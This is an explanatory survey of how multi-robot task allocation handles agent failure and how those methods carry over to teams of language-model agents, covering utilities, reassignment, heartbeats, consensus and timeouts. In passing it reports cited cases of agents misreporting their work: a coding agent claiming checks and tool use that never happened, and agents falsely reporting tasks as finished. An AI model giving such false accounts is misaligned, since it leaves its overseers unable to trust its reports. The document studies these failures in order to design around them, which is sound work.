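# Robust task allocation when agents fail: multi-robot methods and teams of language-model agents

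## Task allocation, agent failure, and teams of robots and language models

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which part of a shared job. Computer scientists were studying it by 1980 for networks of computers, and roboticists took it up in the 1990s for teams of mobile robots. Both groups had to ask what happens when a member fails partway through the job. People who run teams of language models now face the same question, with anywhere from a handful to ten thousand agents working on one program or mathematical proof.

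An agent is a robot or a running language-model process that can take a task and act on it. An allocation is the assignment of tasks to agents. Reassignment means changing the allocation during the work, usually because an agent has failed. An agent can fail by stopping altogether, losing an ability it needs, or sending false reports.

### Tasks, costs and utilities

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004), which defines a task as a subgoal that the team must reach to achieve its overall goal and that an agent can reach independently of the other subgoals. A task can have an end, such as delivering a package to room 101, or go on indefinitely, such as watching a building's entrance for intruders.

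For every task it might do, each robot estimates two numbers on a common scale: the quality of the result it expects to produce, $Q$, and the resources it expects to spend, $C$. The utility of giving task $T$ to robot $R$ is then

$$U_{RT} = Q_{RT} - C_{RT}$$

if the robot is capable of the task and the difference is positive, and zero otherwise. A robot that would do a job with quality 20 at cost 10 is therefore exactly as good a choice as one that would do it with quality 15 at cost 5. The best allocation is the one with the highest total utility, after weighting each task by its priority.

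A "greedy" method, which repeatedly makes the available assignment with the highest utility, can miss the best total. Suppose robot A has utility 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, while robot B has utility 9 for task 1 and cannot do task 2. The greedy method gives task 1 to A, which leaves B with nothing useful to do and a total of 10. Giving task 2 to A and task 1 to B yields 18. Gerkey and Matarić note that the greedy method always yields at least half of the best total, and that most of the robot systems they examined used it or something close to it. The Hungarian method, which dates from 1955, finds the best total exactly. They found that it solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III.

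In the same example, if A stops, both of its utilities fall to zero, B takes task 1, and the total drops to 9 with task 2 undone. If A loses only the tool that task 1 requires, only its utility for task 1 falls to zero, and the best total is still 18. Recalculating is easy once the zeros have been entered, but a robot that has stopped does not send a revised estimate. Gerkey and Matarić take the reliability of the machines as given, and they call an allocation optimal if nothing better is possible with the information available in the system. By that definition, an allocation that assigns work to a stopped robot can be optimal if nobody knows the robot has stopped.

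For a language-model agent, quality might be the chance that its code passes the tests, and cost the computing time or money it uses. Copies of one model have the same skills, so their utilities probably differ mostly because of what each copy has already read. The reading needed for a task adds to an agent's cost, much as travel adds to a robot's. This analogy doesn't show how well a language-model agent can estimate its own utility.

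### Three distinctions

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by whether an agent can do several tasks at once, whether any task needs several agents, and whether the team has enough information to plan future assignments or can only match agents to tasks for the present. In the table, the robot examples follow theirs and the language-model examples are illustrations.

| | Robots | Language-model agents |
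|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | A robot that carries one package | A worker that proves one lemma in its own file |
| Several tasks at once | A patrol robot that watches for smoke and open doors on the same round | An agent that reads a server log once, looking for both break-ins and slow queries |
| One agent per task | A package that one robot can lift | A bug in a single function |
| Several agents per task | A package too large for one robot | A code change that one agent writes and another must review |
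| Assignment now | Deciding, at each new camera image, which robot follows which moving target | Giving the next open item to whichever worker is idle |
| Assignment over time | A delivery schedule for packages known in advance | A lead agent's plan of who builds which module, and in what order |

These distinctions determine how hard it is to find the best allocation. If each agent does one task, each task needs one agent, and tasks are assigned only for the present, the Hungarian method finds the best answer quickly. Every other combination is NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases exactly without becoming impractically slow as the team grows. When a team in the easy class loses a member, it can solve the whole problem again, but other teams have to repair the old allocation or accept an approximate solution.

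Being able to reassign agents is useful even when none of them fail. When tasks arrive one at a time and the team cannot move an agent that already has a task, the greedy method guarantees only a third of the best possible total. No other method can guarantee more without some model of future tasks.

All of this assumes that tasks are independent, which Gerkey and Matarić call a strong assumption. It excludes jobs where one task must come before another, and it excludes exploration, where the effort needed to reach a third place depends on which of the first two the robot visited. Linked tasks can be bundled into one large task for several robots, but then the difficulty lies in estimating the utility of each possible group. Gerkey and Matarić expected the classification to apply equally well to software agents. Perhaps it does, but programs and proofs have many parts that can't be done until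 other parts are finished.

### From bidding computers to robot teams

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed the best-known early method for allocating tasks among machines, in which networked computers assign tasks through a process similar to contract negotiation. A computer with a task to hand out becomes its manager and announces it, giving a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle computers compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor and may in turn split the task and announce the pieces.

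Smith's worked example, which he simulated, is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Computer 25, a manager with processing power but no sensors, announces a task that only computers with sensors in a certain area may bid on. Computer 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and computer 25 awards it the task and specifies which two to use. The manager selects bidders that give a good spread of sensors over its area, while each sensor computer chooses a nearby manager to reduce communication problems.

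Smith discusses recovery from failure in two sentences. A manager can detect that its contractor has failed, then announce the contract again and award it to another computer. No computer is so central that its loss stops all negotiation. The design assumes, however, that a lower layer of the network delivers messages reliably, and Smith considered it best suited to jobs that split into relatively independent parts. The computers share no memory, so a contractor must receive everything it needs by message.

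Lynne Parker designed ALLIANCE, one of the earliest systems for allocating tasks among robots, to handle faults such as flat batteries, jammed wheels and lost radio contact. Each robot keeps a level of "impatience" about tasks that others have taken and a level of "acquiescence" about its own, so that it can take over a stalled task or give one up. According to Gerkey and Matarić, M+, from 1999, was the first robot system to allocate tasks by auction. ALLIANCE and M+ both allow tasks to be reassigned, but MURDOCH, which Gerkey and Matarić built a few years later, does not. Most multi-robot systems in 2004 had fewer than eleven robots.

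### What a language-model team consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program called the harness lets it use tools. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's findings are either in that window or in a file, and if its process ends, any findings not saved to a file are lost.

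In a language-model team, several of these agents, each with its own context window, divide one job. A coordinator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, assigns tasks and tracks their progress. The workers exchange messages or share files.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers at the AI company Anthropic took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem. They told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual machine with no internet access, containing a command line, a file editor and Lean. Finished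 proofs went into a shared repository, where a grading program checked them, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

When the researchers ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. Robot teams seldom face this kind of failure, which can happen even when no individual agent has made a mistake. The researchers removed the shared limit by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

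An earlier project had a different problem. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that dozens of agents had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the same theorem in 11 days, but only after a number of failed attempts in which the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A team can evidently fail in this way without any single agent stopping. The remedy was Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that graphs all the statements and their dependencies so that an agent can see what to attempt next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems in the finished proof.

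The November team managed without Prove2Me, using only the general-purpose database. But its agents also started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and the definitions they needed. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of either the model or the tools, and it doesn't establish that better models no longer need the graph.

Teams on this scale are no longer rare. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) recounts how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43 million lines of Lean. The code proves the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. The agents received a plan with about a hundred milestones at the start, so they did not have to work out the division of labour from nothing. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show this plan in *The Classification of Finite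 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes what is probably the largest team, 10,000 agents that OpenAI directed at the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, explains how users of an ordinary coding product can switch on a lead agent that delegates to several teammates.

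Larger teams are more likely to experience dropout, the complete and lasting loss of an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1% chance of dropping out on a given day, independently of the others. A team of eleven would have about a 90% chance of getting through the day without a loss. A team of 1,000 would lose ten agents on an average day, and its chance of losing none would be about one in 23,000.

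How the agents relate to one another may also matter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools that take a defined request and return a defined result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. If that holds generally, methods with a coordinator should transfer more easily than methods in which equals negotiate. The Contract Net falls between the two, since every task has a manager but any member of the network can become one.

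### Robust and resilient allocation

Rossano, Lim and How (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, distinguish robustness, which means preparing for trouble before the work starts, from resilience, which means responding once trouble appears. Robust allocation suits uncertainty that the planners know about in advance, and it usually relies on redundancy. If travel times are unpredictable, for instance, the planner sends several robots to the same task so that at least one is likely to arrive in time. In resilient allocation, the team detects an unexpected disruption and then either solves the whole allocation problem again or repairs the affected part.

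Redundancy uses extra resources on every job, even when nothing goes wrong, while waiting until help is needed can delay the team. Rossano and colleagues combine the two approaches in simulated disaster relief, where debris that only another type of robot can clear may block a search robot. Their method gives the clearing robots useful work close to the places where they might be needed. This raised the expected value of the mission by up to 15% over redundant assignment. In a second version, the team starts without any probabilities. A search robot that meets an obstacle first tries to get round it alone. As its progress falls behind expectation, the estimated chance that it will need help rises, so a clearing robot can move closer before help is requested. The gain over waiting for a confirmed request was up to 18%. These are best cases from simulation, and the uncertainty concerns what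 a task will require, not whether a robot will survive. The results therefore support mixing the two approaches more than any particular defence against dropout.

Both approaches have counterparts in a language-model team. Two agents could start on the same lemma from the outset, or the database could reopen a claimed lemma when the agent working on it stops responding. The second option looks easier than it would be for robots, because a coordinator can start a fresh copy of a model with far less effort than it takes to replace a broken robot in the field. But it depends on some conditions that the robot methods take for granted. The replacement must be able to do the task without all the information in its predecessor's context window, and the system must detect that the predecessor has stopped responding.

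Failures must also be reasonably independent, or the replacement will fail too. Few experiments have tested this directly on language-model teams, but the design of Martin's team gives a reason to doubt that their failures are independent. Its 1,000 agents had separate virtual machines, yet they all ran the same model and reached it through a single gateway. A fault in that gateway could have cut off every agent at once, along with any replacement the lead tried to assign.

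## Deciding which failures to plan for

Whether reassignment works depends on how agents fail, so designers should write down a failure model before choosing a method. A failure model describes what can fail, what a failed agent can still do, what its teammates can observe, how many failures may happen at once, and whether a failed agent can come back. It should also list the failures the designers have decided to ignore.

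### Kinds of failure

| Failure | Meaning | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The agent stops and sends nothing more | A robot's battery goes flat | The process running the agent dies |
| Partial | The agent keeps running and communicating but can no longer do some or all of its task | A robot loses its laser scanner but can still drive | An agent repeats one failing command until it runs out of steps |
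| Communication | Messages arrive late, damaged or not at all | A robot drives out of radio range | A worker's result never reaches the coordinator |
| Byzantine | The agent behaves arbitrarily, which includes sending false or inconsistent reports | A robot with a faulty position sensor reports visiting a room it never entered | An agent reports that a task is done when it isn't |
| Slowness | The agent works correctly but delays the rest of the team, which makes it a straggler | A robot crawls over loose gravel | An agent waits minutes for each reply from an overloaded model service |

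Dias, Zinck and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments*, use a coarser division into communication failure, partial malfunction and robot death. In a partial malfunction, a robot loses the use of some of its resources but can still plan for itself or communicate with whatever plans for it, so it can help with its own recovery, for instance by passing on tasks it can no longer do. A robot that can neither plan nor communicate with its planner counts as dead, even if it can still move. This distinction is harder to apply to language-model agents. An agent that has lost track of its task can't plan properly, which arguably makes it dead by this definition, but it may keep sending confident progress reports.

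A dead robot can also look the same as one that has lost communication. The robots that Dias and colleagues used could detect one another only by wireless, so a silent robot might be dead or merely out of reach. In one experiment, three robots had to visit 23 places while the researchers blocked between 20% and 100% of their messages. The total cost rose until about 60% of messages were missing and then levelled off. The team sometimes did better with no communication than with 60% loss. When robot A gives a task to robot B and B's acknowledgement goes missing, both robots keep the task. With no messages, the robots just follow their original allocation, which in this case was a good one. Each result averages only three runs, but duplicated work is a risk for any team that confirms assignments by message. A failure model should therefore specify whether messages fail occasionally or completely.

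A message can also arrive and still be useless. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of faulty handoff between language-model agents: missing data, references that have drifted, corrupted content, and gaps in capability.

There are recorded cases of many of the failures in the language-model column. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in OpenAI's coding tool Codex that claimed to have started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) collects user reports about agent software. In one report, helper agents finished their work but occupied their execution slots for more than 11 minutes while new requests waited.

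Some failures affect more than one agent. In another of She's cases, a test run used 6.3 GB of memory and crashed the gateway program that all the agents depended on, so every active session lost its state. In a third, one agent's runaway loop triggered a limit on model calls that applied to every agent. *FLARE* (2026), which tested 16 multi-agent applications, includes a case where one agent wrote a script that needed a nonexistent software package, and the resulting errors crashed a different agent. The memory crash and the call limit are common-cause failures, in which one event or shared defect makes several agents fail together. A failure model that covers each agent separately will miss them.

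### What two founding papers assume

*ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) lists eight assumptions behind a system in which robots take over tasks from teammates that make no progress. *Sold!* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2002) lists nine for MURDOCH, which allocates tasks by auction. Many of these assumptions are problems the method must tolerate, such as unreliable communication and parts that can break at any time. Others are conditions the method relies on, and these are the ones to check before using it on a different kind of team.

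Both papers assume honest robots. Parker makes this assumption because designers build such robots to work as a team, and she excludes adversarial settings such as robot soccer. Gerkey and Matarić argue that they can rule out greed and dishonesty because they programmed the robots themselves. That argument is weaker for language-model agents, whose behaviour comes largely from training rather than from rules somebody wrote.

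A robot that isn't designed to deceive can still be wrong about its own progress. In Parker's example, robots A and B have to unload boxes from a truck and move them to conveyor belts. Dirt on A's camera stops it from finding any more boxes, but A doesn't detect the problem and keeps trying to unload. B eventually takes over the unloading because no boxes are arriving. A's undetected fault does little harm because B has separate evidence of A's progress. When a language-model worker reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, the coordinator may have no such evidence unless it opens the files or runs the tests.

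Agents seem to be poor at looking for that evidence unprompted. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents using 2026 models worked from separate containers on behalf of different people or organisations. They found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against its source, although some agents redid calculations. In one contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record in the designated place. Some agents in the study had opposing interests, which makes the setting harsher than a team with one owner, but this false report came from an agent on the lead's own side.

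The table below applies both lists to language-model teams. Its verdicts are judgements, based on recorded cases where a row names a study and otherwise inferred from how such teams usually work.

| Assumption | System | Language-model teams | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can sometimes detect the effects of its own actions | ALLIANCE | Holds in part | Tools return results, but Chen and colleagues record an agent claiming checks that never ran |
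| An agent can sometimes detect what teammates with overlapping skills are doing | ALLIANCE | Holds in part | A shared task database helps, but agents in separate containers see only messages |
| Agents are honest and cooperative | Both | Fails | Shekkizhar and colleagues record false reports of finished work, whatever the intent |
| Communication can fail | Both | Holds | Messages can time out, and a gateway fault can cut agents off |
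| Sensors and effectors are imperfect | ALLIANCE | Holds | Tools, which play both roles, can return errors or incomplete results |
| Any part can fail | Both | Holds | She records a test run that brought down a whole gateway |
| A failed agent may be unable to report its failure | ALLIANCE | Holds | A dead process sends nothing |
| An agent may be unaware of its own partial failure | MURDOCH | Holds | Chen and colleagues record an agent that forgot its earlier edits and began planning afresh |
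| No central store holds complete knowledge of the world | ALLIANCE | Holds in part | Teams often share files, but these contain only what agents have recorded |
| Agents are physical machines | MURDOCH | Fails | A coordinator can start another copy without moving any equipment |
| Agents have different skills | MURDOCH | Holds in part | Copies of one model differ mainly in their tools, permissions and reading |
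| Agents can do many kinds of task | MURDOCH | Holds | One model can write code, search documents and review work |
| No model predicts the sequence of tasks | MURDOCH | Holds in part | A lead may plan most tasks in advance, but others appear during the work |
| An agent that oversees a task can judge its progress and completion | MURDOCH | Holds in part | A proof checker can settle the matter, but a research report has no equivalent |

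The difficulties that multi-robot methods plan for apply almost unchanged to teams of language-model agents. The conditions those methods rely on hold less well, especially honest reports and an overseer that can judge progress. Parker's two assumptions about detection do hold if read literally, since they require only a probability greater than zero. But a team that rarely notices problems will be slow to correct them, so both assumptions count as only partly met here.

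Neither list covers whether failures are independent. Parker wanted the team to accomplish as much of its mission as possible despite any single failure, but reassigning tasks can't achieve that when the failed part is a gateway that every agent uses.

### How often robots break down

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle in search-and-rescue or military use. One study covered the World Trade Center rescue effort, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests at Fort Leonard Wood. The mean time between failures was only 6 to 20 hours. The main source of failures varied between studies. Effectors, the parts that move a robot or act on its surroundings, accounted for half of the failures in one study, while the control system accounted for 54% in another.

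Most of these failures probably interrupted the work, but many did not last long enough to count as dropout. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reviews a study in which 94% of failures suspended the robot's task until somebody repaired it. In two other sources, two-thirds of failures were repairable in the field. A failure model for robots should therefore include robots that return to the team.

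These figures can help to decide how many losses to plan for. If a robot fails at a constant rate, with mean time $m$ between failures, its chance of failing within $t$ hours is

$$p = 1 - e^{-t/m}$$

If robots fail independently and nobody repairs them during the job, the chance that more than $f$ out of $n$ fail is

$$P(X > f) = \sum_{k=f+1}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five robots work on a four-hour job and each averages 20 hours between failures, each has an 18% chance of failing during the job, and the chance of losing more than two is about 4%. If each averages 6 hours, the chance of losing more than two is about 47%. A plan that can absorb two losses is reasonable in the first case, but in the second it would fail almost half the time. Since the field data are more than twenty years old, a modern team needs its own value of $m$.

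### How language-model teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent LLM systems. The researchers examined seven systems with the help of six expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure across 1,642 transcripts. System design problems, which include disobeying the task's instructions, made up 44.2% of the failures, poor coordination between agents 32.35%, and missing or faulty checks 23.5%.

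None of the 14 kinds of failure is a crashed agent. The closest are repeating a step (15.7%), ending too early (6.2%), losing part of the conversation history (2.8%) and restarting the conversation (2.2%). Even if reassigning the task to a fresh agent fixed all four, it would address only about 27% of the failures. In the rest, the agents keep working but misunderstand the job, fail to coordinate or let errors through.

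Even 27% is probably too high. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and found that step repetition was common in both successful and failed runs. Faulty checking was much more strongly associated with failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined failures in three systems by hand. Running out of allowed rounds, the failure most like an agent stopping, accounted for 17% of failures in one system, 5% in another and none in the third. The other failures were mistakes in the work, such as incorrect code or a badly divided task. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 29, 19 and 39 failures, so they are rough.

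A later classification by Shekkizhar and colleagues lists 20 kinds of failure, and again none is a dead agent. Perhaps the closest is a lead agent submitting its result before its teammates have replied, which happened more often as teams grew. The researchers note that current software can't distinguish a pending request from a deadlock. They give no overall failure rates because they ran each model only in a harness that suited it, and so could not fully separate the model's effect from the harness's.

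*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models. Agents had trouble recovering from an error in 94.9% of them and trouble reaching a consensus in 83.4%. Reasoning errors were no more common in failed debates than in a sample of successful ones. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. In a debate, every agent works on the same question, so these percentages don't describe teams that divide a job. The results do suggest that adding agents helps little if the team can't correct its mistakes.

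Replacing a worker also helps little when the coordinator made the decisive mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in two hand-designed systems clustered in the early steps, where a central coordinator plans the job and assigns tasks. Robot teams can also fail this way. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (2019) gives the example of a faulty plan that leaves one robot idle while two others search the same area and interfere with each other, even though all three work properly.

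Bug reports from users contain many more stoppages. Chen and colleagues examined 255 bugs in four popular agent products and toolkits, each triggered by a particular response from the language model. They counted 108 silent errors, 71 crashes, 34 visible error messages, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs. Crashes, loops and hangs make up 44%. But these are bugs that people noticed and discussed, many of them involve a single agent, and the researchers excluded network faults. The mix also varies between products. Crashes were 79% of the cases in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and 2% in Codex, where 68% were silent errors.

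Stoppages may become a smaller share of failures as models improve. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of single agents, found that the stronger models failed mostly by producing wrong output. The smallest models more often ran out of steps, which accounted for up to 43% of one model's failures. *MASLab* (2025) tested a team of agents using a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. On one set of mathematics problems, 57% of the team's failures occurred because badly formatted text left it without a final answer. Neither study tested one team with successive models, so the trend is an inference.

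The small share of crashes in transcript studies may also be partly due to how researchers collect data, since a run ended by a network fault may never produce a transcript worth classifying. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes silent failures in a working agent system that went unnoticed for hours or months. It contrasts them with 156 serious incidents in the services that run language models, where the symptoms were outages and delays. Such outages can stop agents, but none of these studies measures how often agents drop out of a working team. The hang rates of 5% to 40% in She's experiments are simulation settings.

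### A failure model for a coding team

For a coordinator and twenty coding agents that all run the same model, a failure model consistent with this evidence might contain the following entries:

- Up to three workers may stop for good during a job, without warning. Reassignment deals with this directly.
- A worker may loop, lose a tool or forget earlier work while still sending messages. Reassignment helps once the coordinator has evidence other than the worker's own reports.
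- Messages may arrive late or never, so two workers may end up doing the same task.
- A worker may report work that it has not done. Its replacement may do the same, so the team needs a separate check.
- The model service may fail for every agent at once, in which case the work waits.
- The coordinator may divide the job badly. Moving tasks between workers won't repair the plan.
- The designers ignore deliberate sabotage and the loss of the shared repository.

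Classical reassignment mainly addresses the first entry. The entries also differ in how easily a program can detect them. *UniACE* (2026) separates execution failures, such as timeouts, exceeded step limits and overfull context windows, from decision failures, such as faulty reasoning. Execution failures leave explicit signals while the agent runs, but finding a decision failure usually requires reading what the agent did. The limit of three lost workers is a placeholder, which the team should replace with a figure from its own logs.

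## Detecting that an agent has failed

A coordinator can learn of a failure in four ways: the agent reports it, the agent's regular signals stop, the agent misses a deadline, or its measured progress falls behind expectation. The later methods depend less on the failing agent's cooperation and catch more kinds of failure, but they require more knowledge of the task.

### Reports from the agent itself

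Suppose two robots have agreed to carry a table upstairs, and one of them finds that the staircase is too narrow. If it dropped the goal without saying so, the other robot would be left holding its end of the table. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) sets out a theory of joint intentions that rules this out. Team members stay committed to a shared goal until they all mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member that privately reaches one of these conclusions may stop pursuing the goal, but it takes on a new goal of making that conclusion known to the whole team.

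Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, built this duty into a program called STEAM. STEAM agents announce that a shared goal is finished or unachievable, but they first weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against how likely teammates are to act without it and how much harm that would do. However, an agent that has crashed cannot report. In a combat simulation before STEAM, Tambe had seen a scout helicopter crash into a hillside and the rest of its company wait indefinitely for its message. STEAM therefore also records which roles each part of the plan needs, so that once the others see or hear that the only scout is gone, they can infer that scouting has failed and give the role to somebody else.

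A language-model worker's instructions can easily include the same duty, but the worker can report only the failures it recognises. The previous section described agents that forgot their own edits or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. Agents can also misjudge how long they have been working. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long their finished runs had taken. Their estimates were close when they could consult timestamps in their transcripts. Without timestamps and similar clues, the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 5.4.

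### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that an agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The coordinator declares a failure when it misses several in a row. Suppose an agent sends one every 10 seconds, the network loses 10% of them at random, and the coordinator acts after three misses. It will notice a crash within about 30 seconds. But the network will also drop three in a row from a healthy agent about once every three hours, so a coordinator with twenty agents would raise about six false alarms an hour. Waiting for six misses doubles the delay and cuts false alarms to about one every 150 hours. Real networks often lose messages in bursts, which makes long gaps more common than this calculation suggests.

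What a heartbeat shows about a language-model agent depends on which part of the software sends it. If the harness sends it from a separate thread, it shows only that the harness is running, and the model could be repeating the same failing command for hours. If the agent has to finish a step before the next heartbeat is sent, an agent stuck in a loop still appears healthy because it keeps finishing steps, while an agent waiting on a long test run appears to have crashed.

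Such quiet periods are common. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls by coding agents that 43 developers used in their daily work. Only 4% of the calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of tool time. Agents can also be quiet while they think. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe a user who asked an agent to work on a hard question for 75 seconds. The agent thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock.

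If the coordinator runs on the same machine as the worker, it can detect a crash without heartbeats by using the operating system to check whether the worker's process still exists. Across a network, it can only infer a crash from missing messages.

### Why silence cannot prove a crash

If message delays have no upper limit, a coordinator cannot tell from silence alone whether a worker has crashed, however long it waits. Suppose a worker's last message arrives at noon. The worker may have crashed a moment later, or it may still be working while the network delays its messages until after one o'clock. The coordinator receives nothing before one o'clock in either case, so if it declares the worker dead at half past twelve, it may be wrong.

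Handling a failure is harder when several agents have to agree on something, such as which of them takes over. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic method can guarantee agreement if a single agent may crash and messages may be arbitrarily late, even if the network eventually delivers every message.

In the proof, each agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and all the agents that keep working must settle on the same value. Each outcome must be possible for some starting values, or the problem would be trivial. A state of the whole system is undecided if it can still lead to either outcome.

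1. At least one starting state is undecided. If none were, there would be two starting states that differ in only one agent's value but lead to different outcomes. If that agent crashes before sending anything, the others cannot tell the two states apart, so they must reach the same outcome in both, which is a contradiction.
2. From any undecided state, the network can deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system undecided. Otherwise the outcome would depend on what one particular agent does next. The others could not finish without hearing from that agent, yet they have to be able to, because it might have crashed.
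3. By repeating the second step, the network can deliver every message while the agents never decide.

Agents can still reach agreement in practice, although the theorem rules out a guarantee. A run goes on forever without agreement only if the timing is persistently unlucky, and methods that make random choices can reach agreement with probability one.

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked how much information about crashes is enough to get around the theorem. They gave each agent a failure detector, a component that lists the agents it suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong, and the detector can later remove an agent from it. Completeness measures whether detectors suspect the agents that have crashed, and accuracy measures whether they avoid suspecting working ones.

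| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Every working agent eventually suspects every crashed agent permanently |
| Weak completeness | For every crashed agent, at least one working agent eventually suspects it permanently |
| Strong accuracy | Nobody suspects an agent before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is at least one working agent that nobody ever suspects |
| Eventual strong accuracy | After some point, no working agent suspects another working agent |
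| Eventual weak accuracy | After some point, there is at least one working agent that no working agent suspects |

A useful failure detector must both suspect failed agents (completeness) and avoid suspecting working ones (accuracy), since it could achieve either alone by suspecting everybody or nobody. Chandra and Toueg proved that weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy are enough for agents to reach agreement, provided that a majority of them keep working. A detector can therefore make many mistakes, as long as there is at least one working agent that it eventually stops suspecting.

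One practical design starts with a short timeout and lengthens it whenever a suspected agent turns out to be alive. If message delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout will eventually exceed it and the false suspicions will stop. A coordinator of language-model agents often has a simpler option, which is to terminate the suspected process so that the suspicion becomes correct. If it cannot reach the process, it can use time-limited contracts, which lapse unless the worker renews them.

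All of these definitions concern crashes, so a detector can satisfy every one of them and still miss an agent that repeats the same steps without making progress.

### Choosing a timeout

A deadline for the whole task detects agents stuck in loops as well as those that crash, but it also stops healthy agents that are slow. How often this happens depends on how much the run times of healthy agents vary.

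Suppose that healthy runs have a median of 10 minutes and a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the run times follow a bell curve. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of those logarithms. About two-thirds of runs then fall within a factor of $e^\sigma$ of the median. With median $m$ and timeout $\tau$, the share of healthy runs that the coordinator stops is

$$P(T > \tau) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(\tau/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

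where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Log-standard deviation | Middle two-thirds of runs | Healthy runs stopped at 20 minutes | Timeout that stops only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 to 12 minutes | 0.03% | 16 minutes |
| 0.5 | 6 to 16 minutes | 8% | 32 minutes |
| 1.0 | 4 to 27 minutes | 24% | 1.7 hours |
| 1.8 | 2 to 60 minutes | 35% | 11 hours |

A delivery robot on a familiar route might belong in the first row. With a log-standard deviation of 1.0, the same 20-minute timeout stops almost a quarter of healthy runs. A timeout that lets 99% of healthy runs finish leaves a crashed agent undetected for well over an hour.

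By the available measurements, language-model agents belong near the bottom of the table. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, a coding agent took a median of 38 seconds to respond to a request, but one response in ten took more than 6.4 minutes and one in a hundred more than 43.9 minutes. The last two figures both fit a log-normal distribution with a log-standard deviation of about 1.8. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found long tails in other kinds of work, across ten applications. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Claude Code took an average of 13 hours to carry out a research project and write it up, but more than 40 hours on some runs.

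These figures mix easy and hard requests. A coordinator could reduce the spread by setting a separate timeout for each task, perhaps based on the agent's own forecast of how long the task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested such forecasts on 222 tasks with no time limit. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for its GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high. Even after correcting for each model's average bias, the remaining errors would have a log-standard deviation of about 1.2 or 1.3, assuming they are log-normal. A timeout at twice the corrected forecast would then stop nearly 30% of healthy runs.

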